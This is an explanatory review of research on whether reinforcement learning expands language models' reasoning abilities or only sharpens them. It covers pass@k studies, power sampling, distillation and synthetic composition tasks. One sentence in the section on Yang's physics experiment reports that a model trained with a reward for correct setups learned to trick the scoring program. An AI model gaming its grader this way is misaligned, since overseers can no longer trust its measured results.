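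The trained models scored higher with one try per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them on every benchmark within tens to hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128, or roughly 24 problems. Even a trained model that led its base model by nearly 30 points at k = 1 eventually fell behind as k increased. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in coding and in maths problems with pictures, where the base models had already learned to follow instructions.

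The averages cross because training moves success rates towards both extremes. On Minerva, more problems had success rates near 100% after training, fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, and more had a rate of zero. Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set 2% of the time, and after training it solves 90% of them every time and the rest never. Its pass@1 rises from 2% to 90%, while its pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 90%.

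In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. A poor choice of algorithm doesn't seem to be the cause, because Yue and colleagues tried six popular ones, and with each the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling 32 responses per training problem instead of 8 helped only slightly, as did raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. This fits the earlier result that such a penalty does little to protect responses that are becoming less likely.

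### Could the base models be guessing?

Base models benefit more from lucky guesses in maths, because their wrong answers are more varied and each different answer is another chance to hit the right one. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of the final answers in 32 responses to a question, which reflects how evenly the responses spread over different answers. For one small model, training roughly halved this entropy, from 1.30 to 0.66.

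Yue and colleagues took the GSM8K problems that a model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time, and read every response with a correct final answer. The base model solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one response contained correct reasoning. The trained model also solved 25, with correct reasoning on 23. On the harder AIME problems, the counts were 5 out of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 out of 6 for the trained model. So guessing doesn't explain the result at these budgets. The coding results, where luck matters less, also support this.

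The check is less reassuring when the model gets more tries. If a verifier wrongly passes one in every 2,000 incorrect responses, a model that can't solve a problem has a 98% chance of passing at least once in 8,192 tries.

Yue and colleagues also tried to show that the trained model's solutions were ones the base model would write anyway. They sampled 16 responses from each model to two AIME problems and computed each response's perplexity under the base model:

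perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) ),

where T is the number of tokens. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the base model's own range, so the base model found them at least as predictable as its own writing.

This evidence is weak because it covers only two problems and because perplexity averages over all tokens, while a solution can depend on very few of them. If the base model gives each token in a 1,000-token response a probability of 90%, the perplexity is 1.11. Changing one of those probabilities to one in a million raises the perplexity only to 1.13, but makes the base model 900,000 times less likely to write that response.

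### Counting the problems gained and lost

Two models can have the same pass@k and solve different problems. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted problems by whether both models, only the trained model, only the base model, or neither solved them. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 samples for each maths problem and between 1,024 and 16,384 for other tasks, including coding, logic puzzles, science and factual questions. In all six pairs below, the base model already writes out its reasoning at length. ProRL is a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an unusually long training run, and the numbers in the other names are sizes in billions of parameters.

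| Trained model | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Chance alone would produce equal gains and losses on average. It could explain a split of 16 gains to 23 losses, but 48 to 175 is far too uneven to be chance.

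Most of the improvement came on problems both the trained model and its base could solve. On one hard graph-colouring task, where neighbouring points must get different colours, the first version of ProRL solved 96% of problems on the first try and its base solved 12%. With 2,048 tries, both solved every problem. On a task that involves counting legs, ProRL solved 28% on one try and its base solved 4%, but with 1,024 tries the base solved 40% and ProRL solved 30%. ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of tries on three other puzzle tasks, so its gains aren't all noise.

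Solutions by a third language model, Claude Sonnet 4, give some independent evidence that the changes are real. ProRL had lower perplexity than its base on Claude's solutions to olympiad maths problems that only ProRL had solved (1.38 against 1.65), and higher perplexity on solutions to those that only the base had solved (1.83 against 1.51).

Easy benchmarks only partly explain why the trained models solved so few problems that their base models could not. Some benchmarks do leave nothing to gain. In another of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, the base model solved all 40 problems of a 2023 maths contest within 256 tries, so the trained model could only match it or do worse. But ProRL version 2's base model failed on 136 maths problems, and the trained model solved only 9 of them. On the other tasks, the base model failed on 705 problems, and the trained model solved 39 of them.

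Longer training mostly worsened the balance between problems gained and lost. Wu and colleagues followed a model through 300 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On the olympiad problems, it had gained 13 and lost 22 after 30 steps, and had gained 5 and lost 61 after 300. On AIME 2025, the model was briefly ahead of its base at pass@256, by one problem out of 30, and then fell behind.

### Finishing in time, or knowing more

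Yang's comparison of twenty pairs, an unreviewed preprint by a single author dated 27 October 2026, concerns the gain in pass@1 itself. Since an unfinished response scores zero, part of that gain can come simply from finishing more often:

pass@1 = (share of responses that finish) × (share of finished responses that are correct).

Suppose a base model finishes half its responses and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 40%. After training, it finishes 80% and gets 85% of those right, for a score of 68%. Of the 28-point gain, Yang attributes 0.30 × 0.85, or 25.5 points, to finishing and 0.50 × 0.05, or 2.5 points, to reliability. Before making this split, Yang sets aside a third part, called reach. This is the trained model's score on problems where the base model finished all eight tries and got every one wrong, minus the base model's score on problems where the trained model did the same.

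At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing more responses. At the limit each model trained under, sixteen of the twenty base models already finished at least 93% of their physics responses. In these sixteen pairs, reliability added an average of 3.2 points to the physics score and finishing added 0.2. In the other four, reliability added an average of 0.2 points and finishing added 7.8. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four physics and maths sets.

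Even the apparent successes mostly disappeared under closer examination. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. For 121 of them, the base model drew 56 more samples per problem and solved 87. Both models then wrote new responses to the remaining 34, and the trained model was no longer the only one to succeed on 22. On another 9, the difference in score was due to the form of the answer, such as an option letter in place of a value, which left 3. Yang found 2 more by reading the other 23 problems, so 5 of the 144, or 3.5%, held up.

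These results depend partly on how reach is defined. If the base model never gets a problem right but leaves some responses unfinished, Yang doesn't count the trained model's success as reach. Such problems account for between a tenth and a third of the gain, and with 64,000 tokens the base models solve fewer than half of the ones the trained models get right. Counting them would raise reach above 2 points only for ProRL version 2, to 6.7. The main physics set also leaves out problems that one particular base model never solved, which limits how much reach can be measured on it. On a harder set without that filter, reach was still at most 1.8 points, though 13 of the 19 clearest wins for two of the models were confirmed when read. Both models had trained on problems with hints or partial solutions in the prompt.

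Yang tested such help in a small training run with an 8-billion-parameter model. The missing knowledge was the physical setup of a problem, meaning which principle applies and which quantities matter. The base model solved at most 16 of 160 hard training problems in eight tries. Yang supplied the setup in five ways, from a hint in the prompt to a teacher's full derivation.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score on 87 other hard problems from 16% to 26%, mainly because the model finished more often. Hints added one more point, which is within the margin of error, and teacher derivations lowered the score by five points. When Yang rewarded correct setups, the model learned to trick the scoring program. Repeated practice on 60 hard problems raised their success rate from 10% to 28% but did not change the rate on the other 293. Supplied knowledge may still transfer, because each method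 had only one run of at most 60 updates and the test could have missed a gain of about three points.

### Making likely answers likelier

If reinforcement learning mostly makes the base model's correct answers more frequent, a better way of sampling the base model might do the same without further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) raises the probability of each complete response to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes likely responses more likely.

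Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but it acts on each token separately and gives different results. Suppose one opening leads to a single response with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three responses with 20% each. Sampling from Karan and Du's distribution with α = 4 produces the first opening 84% of the time, since 0.4⁴ is much larger than 3 × 0.2⁴. Sampling at the corresponding temperature of 0.25 produces it only 16% of the time, because the power applies to the openings' total probabilities, 40% and 60%. Low temperature can therefore favour an opening with several less likely continuations over one with a single more likely continuation.

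Nobody can add up the powers of all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution by rewriting:

1. Write a block of text with the base model.
2. Pick a random point in the text so far and write a new ending from there.
3. Keep the new ending if it is likelier. If it is less likely, keep it only sometimes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then add the next block.

When the base model proposes the endings, step 3 keeps the new ending with probability min(1, r^(α−1)), where r is the new ending's probability divided by the old ending's. At α = 4, it keeps a new ending that is half as likely as the old one with probability 1/8. With 16 blocks and 10 rewrites per block, the procedure generates over 40 times as many tokens as writing the response once.

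Karan and Du report that their method of sampling from the base model nearly matches GRPO on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and beats it on coding, which the GRPO model was not trained on. Its answers also stay more varied than GRPO's over many samples. The method needs no verifier, so these gains can't come from feedback about which answers are correct.

Power sampling did less well in an independent test by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026). *What RL Brings to Reasoning* used three base models that they had also trained with GRPO. On MATH500, power sampling gained 2.4 to 3.5 points, which was 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, it did no better than always choosing the most likely token. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition nearly doubled.

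Repetitive text can be very probable without being useful, and power sampling favours whatever is probable. Reinforcement learning favours what the verifier accepts. On easier problems the two often coincide, because the base model's likeliest answers tend to be right, but on hard problems they differ. "Sharpening" is a fair name for making existing successes more frequent, but it doesn't imply that a model could get the same result just by favouring its most probable outputs more strongly.

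### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the choices that accounted for the improvement. They used a purely pretrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

Their hybrid procedure compares the two models' most likely next tokens at each step. It uses the trained model's token if they differ and samples from the base model if they agree. Only about 4% of tokens came from the trained model, yet the hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

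The trained model habitually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word raised its score considerably, to 13.2%. Borrowing later tokens from the trained model added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own most likely token where the two models disagreed added only 1.5 points, so most of the 5.2-point gain came from the trained model's particular tokens rather than from taking the most likely token.

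Pausing to reflect doesn't fully explain the improvement, either. The trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per response, but a rule that made the base model write it after certain formulas cut the score to 4.5%. When the hybrid solved problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

Zhang and colleagues describe these as a few decisions, but hybrid responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens per response. Each one also changes everything the base model writes afterwards. The hybrid's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

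At k = 256, the base model and the trained model both solved about 61.5% of the problems, in line with Yue and colleagues' finding. More surprisingly, the hybrid solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is not quite. A mixture that chose between the models once per response, with the same pass@1, solved 61.5%. So the trained model's choices may be useful on hard problems despite its poor results at large k. Combined with the base model's variety, they may solve more problems than either model does alone. This doesn't show that training created reasoning the base model lacked, because the hybrid is a different sampling procedure and 256 tries can't reveal everything a model might write.

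### Solutions the model no longer starts

The trained model may also still be able to solve a problem that drops out of the count if it begins differently. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, tested this with Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For 4, 5, 7 and 9 with a target of 24, one solution is 4 × 7 − 9 + 5. A program can list every solution, so Zhou and Li knew which ones a model was missing.

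A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained with PPO. Between steps 50 and 275, its pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while its pass@256 fell from 59.6% to 38.5%. The average share of a puzzle's solutions that the model found in 320 tries fell from 34% to 11%.

The trained model completed a solution 1.8% of the time for openings it now rarely chose. When Zhou and Li supplied only the first number and operation, such as "4 ×", it completed one 21.2% of the time. The model from step 50 did so 11.3% of the time with the same help. Training had made the model better at carrying out these solutions but much less likely to start them.

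The model may therefore need only a different first step to solve some of the problems that Wu and colleagues count as lost. But someone has to supply that step, which is easy in Countdown, where there are few to choose from, and much harder for a proof. Mixing parts of the final network with the version from training step 50 recovered some of the variety automatically, producing 37% more solutions with no loss in pass@1.

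The experiment's result also depends on which model is used as the baseline. The untrained model had a pass@256 of 22.8%, and even the final model solved more problems than that. But fewer than 3% of the untrained model's responses followed the required format, so much of the early rise may come from learning to format answers, which is a real improvement but has little to do with arithmetic.

### Learning from a teacher

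Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger model's responses. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with a version that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The distilled version was well ahead of the base model at every value of k they tested. A version trained by reinforcement learning from the same base showed the usual pattern, beating the base model at small k and falling behind it at large k.

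Imitation gives the student training examples of whatever the teacher writes, including steps that the student would produce only once in a million tries.

Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same maths problems with either supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example solutions, or DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. On the Minerva benchmark, the DAPO model solved more problems on the first try, 40.8% against 36.0% for the fine-tuned model. With 256 tries, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%. Compared with the base model, the fine-tuned model gained 28 Minerva problems and lost 18, while the DAPO model gained 12 and lost 34. Across six benchmarks, fine-tuning never reduced the number of problems solved within 256 tries, while DAPO reduced it on four. DAPO had a net gain on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, but those sets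 have only 30 problems each. In Zhou and Li's experiments, too, a fine-tuned model kept more than twice as many solutions as one trained by reinforcement learning.

In these comparisons, fine-tuning receives whole solutions, while reinforcement learning receives only a verdict on each attempt. The comparisons also don't show how a teacher gains its ability when there is no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek-R1's developers relied on large-scale reinforcement learning, so the reasoning that helped the student solve new problems may partly come from reinforcement learning, even though applying that method directly to the student did not have the same effect.

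### How much does pass@k say about ability?

No particular number of tries defines what a model can solve, since even random tokens would succeed eventually. Yue and colleagues reasonably reply that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 tries, which are practical numbers to run. But "the base model could already solve it" covers very different situations. If the trained model solves a problem every time, Wu and colleagues' table counts it as kept whether the base model solves it every time or only once in 8,192 tries.

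Pass@k at large k rewards variety as well as skill. A model that tries many approaches, even badly, can score higher than one that does a single approach well, if someone identifies the correct attempt. The hybrid and Countdown results both suggest that a trained model's lower pass@k partly reflects lost variety. A fall in pass@k is therefore good evidence that a model will find fewer solutions when sampled in the usual way, but weaker evidence that it has lost the skills those solutions need.

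The models in these studies are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and none of the studies compares a leading commercial system with its own base model. Yang found somewhat more reach on physics in four of the five largest models (0.9 to 1.3 points) than in the smaller ones (−0.7 to 0.7). But most of the largest model's reach disappeared under a more lenient grader, and the number of training steps hardly predicted reach. It is unknown whether much larger models trained for much longer follow the same pattern.

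Sharpening alone can make a model useful. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a pass@1000 of 63%, but a person who asks once will almost certainly get a wrong answer. Finding a correct answer takes 1,000 tries on average, or 16 million tokens at 16,000 tokens per try, and requires some way to recognise it. Choosing the most common answer won't help if a wrong answer appears more often than the right one. For graph colouring, a short program can check every attempt, so the base model's rare successes are worth almost as much as reliable ones to anyone willing to pay for the computation. For a question with no such check, one correct answer among 999 wrong ones is of little use to the person asking.

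## When does reinforcement learning add abilities the base model lacked?

Reinforcement learning can give a language model new abilities, but in controlled experiments it has mostly done so by teaching the model to combine skills it already had. These experiments use invented tasks because ordinary models are trained on more text than anyone can check. If an ordinary model fails a maths problem 1,000 times and then solves it after reinforcement learning, it may have learned something new or recovered a method from its original training data. With an invented task, researchers can teach a model the component skills and measure what it can do with them before reinforcement learning begins.

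### Combining functions learned one at a time

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 functions that each change a string of characters in a fixed way, and gave them uninformative names like func_16. They showed the code for each function to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, already trained to follow instructions, and had it work out the results for various strings. They then fine-tuned the model on its correct answers with the code removed, so it had to learn what each function did.

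Suppose f puts every character between « and », and g deletes any character that repeats the one before it. Then

f(g(aab)) = f(ab) = «a»«b».

In the opposite order, f turns aab into «a»«a»«b». No two neighbouring characters are the same, so g leaves that string unchanged. A model can compute each function perfectly on its own and still fail when they are combined, by applying them in the wrong order or ignoring one.

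During reinforcement learning, the model received only the functions' names, and its reward was 1 if its final string was correct and 0 otherwise. Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two groups, trained the model on combinations from one group and tested it on combinations from the other. The model had already learned every function in the test but had never been trained on combinations of them.

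| Functions applied in a row | Accuracy after training on single functions | Accuracy after training on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 25% | 64% |
| 3 | near 0% | about 30% |
| 4 | near 0% | 15% |

Training on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90% but hardly helped with combinations. Training on pairs also helped with combinations of three and four functions, which the training never included, though accuracy fell as more functions were combined. The model scored 64% on pairs, as it would if it applied each function correctly 80% of the time with independent errors. At that rate, it would score 51% on three functions and 41% on four, but its actual scores were well below these.

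The starting model already did well on pairs when given many tries, so for pairs the training was mostly sharpening. On problems with five functions, the trained model led the starting model by about 4 percentage points with one try and about 25 points with 1,024. If the training had only sharpened the model, that lead would have shrunk with more tries. A model is also unlikely to produce the right string by luck, so the training brought roughly a quarter of these problems within reach of 1,024 tries.

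The model's mistakes changed too. Yuan and colleagues used another language model to classify the responses to three-function problems. More than half of the starting model's responses ignored the combination, for example by analysing only one function, and over 35% misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, no response ignored the combination, and the most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

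Next-token training on correct solutions for the same pairs, repeated over several rounds, did much worse. The model scored only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on three functions. Unlike next-token training, reinforcement learning also makes wrong responses less likely and draws new samples after every update. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, the number puzzle that Zhou and Li used. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basics of both Countdown and the string functions, after which it solved about 17% of Countdown puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on string combinations alone raised this to 35%, compared with about 20% for reinforcement learning on single string functions. The model trained on combinations also solved about 6% of puzzles with four numbers, while the other models scored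 close to zero. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

### When practising the parts is not enough

In the string experiment, practising single functions did not teach the model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for tasks that update lists and other data structures. For example, a model might start with [1, 2, 3] and have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and insert 5 at position 1. Counting positions from zero, the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3].

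He and colleagues trained one copy of a model on single operations and another on sequences, for the same number of steps. The first copy often got better at single operations but not reliably at sequences. The second got better at sequences and did about as well as the first on single operations. The gap was widest on tasks where the model had to work through several branches and combine the results. Every model was nearly perfect at the single operations in these tasks, but the score of the copy trained only on those operations quickly fell to almost zero on the full task as problems grew larger.

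Small errors can partly explain this. A model that gets 95% of single operations right will complete a sequence of 30 only 21% of the time, compared with 74% for a model that gets 99% right. Once a model succeeds on nearly every single operation, most groups of responses contain no failures, so training on single operations has little left to correct, while long sequences still expose the remaining errors. But error rates can't be the whole explanation, because in the string experiment the untrained model often didn't attempt the combination at all. The results also depend on the task, since greater accuracy on single steps did raise success on chains in the synthetic algebra experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues.

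Combining mathematical skills seems harder. In *OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark of generated maths problems, reinforcement learning on individual skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%. But almost all the models failed when a problem needed two of the skills together. Yuan and colleagues think this is because the training never rewarded combining them. On *OMEGA* problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

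### Does earlier training have to include combinations?

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the string experiment. Its tasks use arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 10, and label the numbers randomly so that knowing ordinary arithmetic helps less. In an evaluation problem, the model starts from a known number and applies a list of operations. For example, starting from 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 10, then 9, then 3. In an inversion problem, the model sees the result and must find the starting number.

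A model can work forwards through the operations, which suits evaluation, or backwards from the result, which suits inversion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on worked solutions with two to five steps. They used only forward solutions for one copy, only backward solutions for another, and both for the third. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps. The table shows accuracy on these longer problems before and after reinforcement learning.

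| Solutions in the fine-tuning data | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The third copy quickly learned which method to use for which problem. The backward-only copy also became much better at long inversion problems, but only if reinforcement learning included problems of that length. More practice on problems of two to five steps made it slightly worse. Neither of the first two copies found the method that was missing from its examples. On the problems that didn't suit them, they scored barely above the 9% expected from guessing blindly among the 11 possible answers.

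In another experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained problems together so that each answer was used in the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if the fine-tuning data had included chains of two. Without those examples, it produced no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does not teach composition from scratch, and note that this is in tension with the work of Yuan and colleagues.

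Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could already solve some of the time, so there were correct combinations to reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight to chains of three or more. Yuan and colleagues' model was also about five times larger, and its pretraining data probably included a lot of code with one function inside another.

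I suspect that guessing also matters. With 11 possible answers, a group of eight blind guesses contains at least one correct answer 53% of the time. A model that can't follow the chain therefore still earns rewards, and these reinforce whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess. In the string task, by contrast, a correct answer nearly always means that the model applied the functions properly.

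Neither experiment varies these factors one at a time. A useful test would give the model that had seen no chains some practice on chains of two before moving to longer ones. If it then learned the longer chains, it had needed an easier starting point rather than worked examples. The string experiment shows that a model can learn to combine skills without worked examples of combinations from the researchers, but not that it can do so when none of its initial attempts combine them correctly.

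### From no successes in 128 tries to solving every puzzle

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) started with a task their model never solved. They adapted it from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. One kind of machine removes the colour at the front of the tape and uses it to choose the robot's path, and another adds a colour at the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing these factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model can't have seen either in pretraining.

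In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the solver must design a factory that accepts a robot if the robot's tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to follow instructions failed all 128 tries on each of 100 test puzzles. From those 12,800 failures, we can be 95% confident that its average success rate was below about 1 in 4,300. It might have solved some of the puzzles with more tries.

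Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every response earned zero reward. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a factory handled correctly. This reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses passed every test. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%, and the final model solved all the test puzzles.

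Each step used 768 responses, so at a success rate of 1 in 10,000 a correct factory would appear about once every 13 steps. Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term for abrupt improvement after a long period with little visible progress. The toy equation for learning from rare successes also gives a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, so this pattern doesn't require a sudden insight. All the puzzles in the family also need a similar method, so learning to solve one can help with the others.

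Partial credit doesn't always get training started. On PREPEND, a harder family, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. A factory can pass many tests for reasons that have little to do with solving the whole problem, so a higher partial score doesn't guarantee that the model is getting closer to a complete solution.

To see how far such learning transfers, Sun and colleagues trained the same kind of model to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a moving or rotating container. They trained on six kinds of scene separately. On scenes that combined two kinds, the model's success rate rose from almost zero to between 60% and 70%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model combined skills better here than in OMEGA because joining two pieces of code is often enough, whereas a maths problem may need a new line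 of reasoning.

Transfer was weaker for harder versions of familiar scenes. Success fell from 70–85% on the basic level to 50–75% on the next, and below 10% two levels above that. On scenes where the ball repeats the same path forever, success stayed near zero. An exact simulator would also handle those scenes, so the model's programs were evidently not fully general. However, this test also appears to have asked for the answer in a different form, which may explain some of the failures.

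### Problems just beyond the model's reach

Even when a task is invented, researchers don't know much of what a model such as Llama or Qwen saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models (100 million parameters) entirely on generated arithmetic word problems. They knew how many operations each problem needed and its subject, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted a response as correct only if every intermediate step and the final answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

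Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. In 128 tries, the model could still solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems from different ranges.

Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on problems with 2 to 10 operations but never pass@128, because the model could already solve these problems within 128 tries. This held for every range of training problems. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on the longer problems by up to 42 percentage points. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the training had not included. The useful training problems were those the model failed on most tries but not all. Problems that were too easy or much too hard did not reliably expand what it could solve.

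The ceiling argument leaves out this process when it treats the sampling distribution as fixed. Practice on problems with 12 operations made the model more likely to solve a problem with 18 before it had been rewarded for solving any of that length.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much exposure to a setting the model needed before reinforcement learning. Pretraining included zoo-style problems of every length, but only the simplest problems, with two operations, from a second setting. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model failed to transfer its skills to that setting. At 1%, it succeeded there even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

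The simple examples apparently taught the model how to read problems in the new setting, after which it could use methods it had learned elsewhere. On the longer problems, its correct solutions often had a different structure from the ones it had seen in the first setting, so it wasn't just copying them with the nouns changed. The 1% figure applies only to this model and this data, and it still amounts to about 100 million tokens.

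Next-token training helped here too. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation between next-token training on solutions with 11 to 14 operations and reinforcement learning on problems in the same range. On the hardest problems, a little next-token training followed by a lot of reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Unlike Yuan and colleagues' next-token runs, this training used correct solutions that the researchers had generated, so the model didn't have to find them itself.

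### Starting before the model has learned from solutions

Developers usually fine-tune a model on written solutions before reinforcement learning. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested whether this order affects the result. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of text, about a fifth of it mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They applied reinforcement learning directly to some copies and first fine-tuned others on one written solution per problem.

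On the GSM8K word problems, reinforcement learning alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32. For a version of the model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, pass@1 rose from about 2% to about 18%. When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on solutions, pass@1 still rose but pass@32 fell. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the sharpening other researchers report comes from the earlier fine-tuning, which narrows the range of solutions the model generates.

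That may be part of the explanation, but Yue and colleagues found sharpening in maths models that had no separate fine-tuning stage. A test that stops at 32 tries could also end before the base model catches up. An early copy may be able to solve a problem but not format the answer correctly. Bansal and colleagues gave the pretrained copies eight worked examples in the prompt to reduce this problem. But they also rewarded correct formatting during training, so some of the gain may still be better formatting.

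Some runs that started from copies trained on 4 to 10 billion tokens failed to improve, depending on the random seed. The results for early copies describe only the runs that did improve, so they show that reinforcement learning can work that early, but not that it does so reliably.

Fine-tuning on written solutions can also widen a model's range if there are enough solutions per problem. When the model learned from about 23 solutions per problem instead of one, fine-tuning alone gave a higher pass@32 than reinforcement learning did. A single solution per problem may narrow the model by teaching it to favour one way of writing an answer.

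These experiments all use small models, but in *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a purely pretrained model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of which are active for each token. They report that the range of problems the model could solve grew at first (expansion), and that training then mainly made the model more reliable within this new range (sharpening).

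If this pattern is general, studies could disagree because they compare models at different points in training. Comparing the start of the first phase with its end would show expansion, while a comparison that began after that phase would show sharpening. But Tang and colleagues describe the first phase as unlocking "dormant pathways", and without knowing what was in the pretraining data, it is hard to tell a new ability from one the model had but rarely used. They also raised the limit on response length from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during the first stage of training, so some of the early growth may have come from the model learning to write out its reasoning, which it rarely did before.

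After the first stage of training, the trillion-parameter model scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME contest, and a model with 104 billion parameters scored 65.3%. Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from this kind of training. The final scores alone can't establish that, because the larger model probably started with more knowledge. Bansal and colleagues measured the gain itself in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and found that the larger one started with a higher score but didn't improve more.

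### Conditions for expansion

Reinforcement learning can add an ability only if the model already has the parts that ability needs. This was true of the string functions and of Countdown, and Zhang and colleagues found that a little exposure to those parts can be enough. Bansal and colleagues found the same with harder competition problems, on which reinforcement learning initially helped their 1-billion-parameter model less. Pretraining the model on 10 billion more tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling its size did.

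The training problems must also leave the model something to learn. If the model already solves every problem within 128 tries, pass@128 can't rise. But easy benchmarks explain only part of the sharpening in published tests, since the ProRL model also failed most problems its base model never solved.

For problems like those, the hard part is getting any useful reward. The model needs occasional successes, partial credit that leads towards a solution, or practice on easier problems that use the same method. Choosing practice problems by difficulty alone isn't enough. Sun and colleagues tried to prepare a model for the HAS puzzles by training it on two other puzzle families that were about equally hard. Training on puzzles about matching colour patterns led to near-complete success on HAS. Training on puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits and compared the resulting numbers did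 not, because those puzzles taught a different skill.

The reward also has to depend on the ability the model is supposed to gain. When training uses only single functions or single list operations, a model that can't combine them gets the same reward as one that can. If the final answer is easy to guess, a model can also be rewarded after using the wrong method. When Zhang and colleagues also rewarded correct intermediate steps, pass@1 on problems longer than those in training rose by 4 to 5 points.

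Finally, training has to continue long enough. If Sun and colleagues had stopped 400 steps after switching to the all-or-nothing reward, they would have measured a success rate below 1% and might have concluded that the model had reached its limit. In a large mixture of problems, the wait could be much longer because each hard problem comes up less often.

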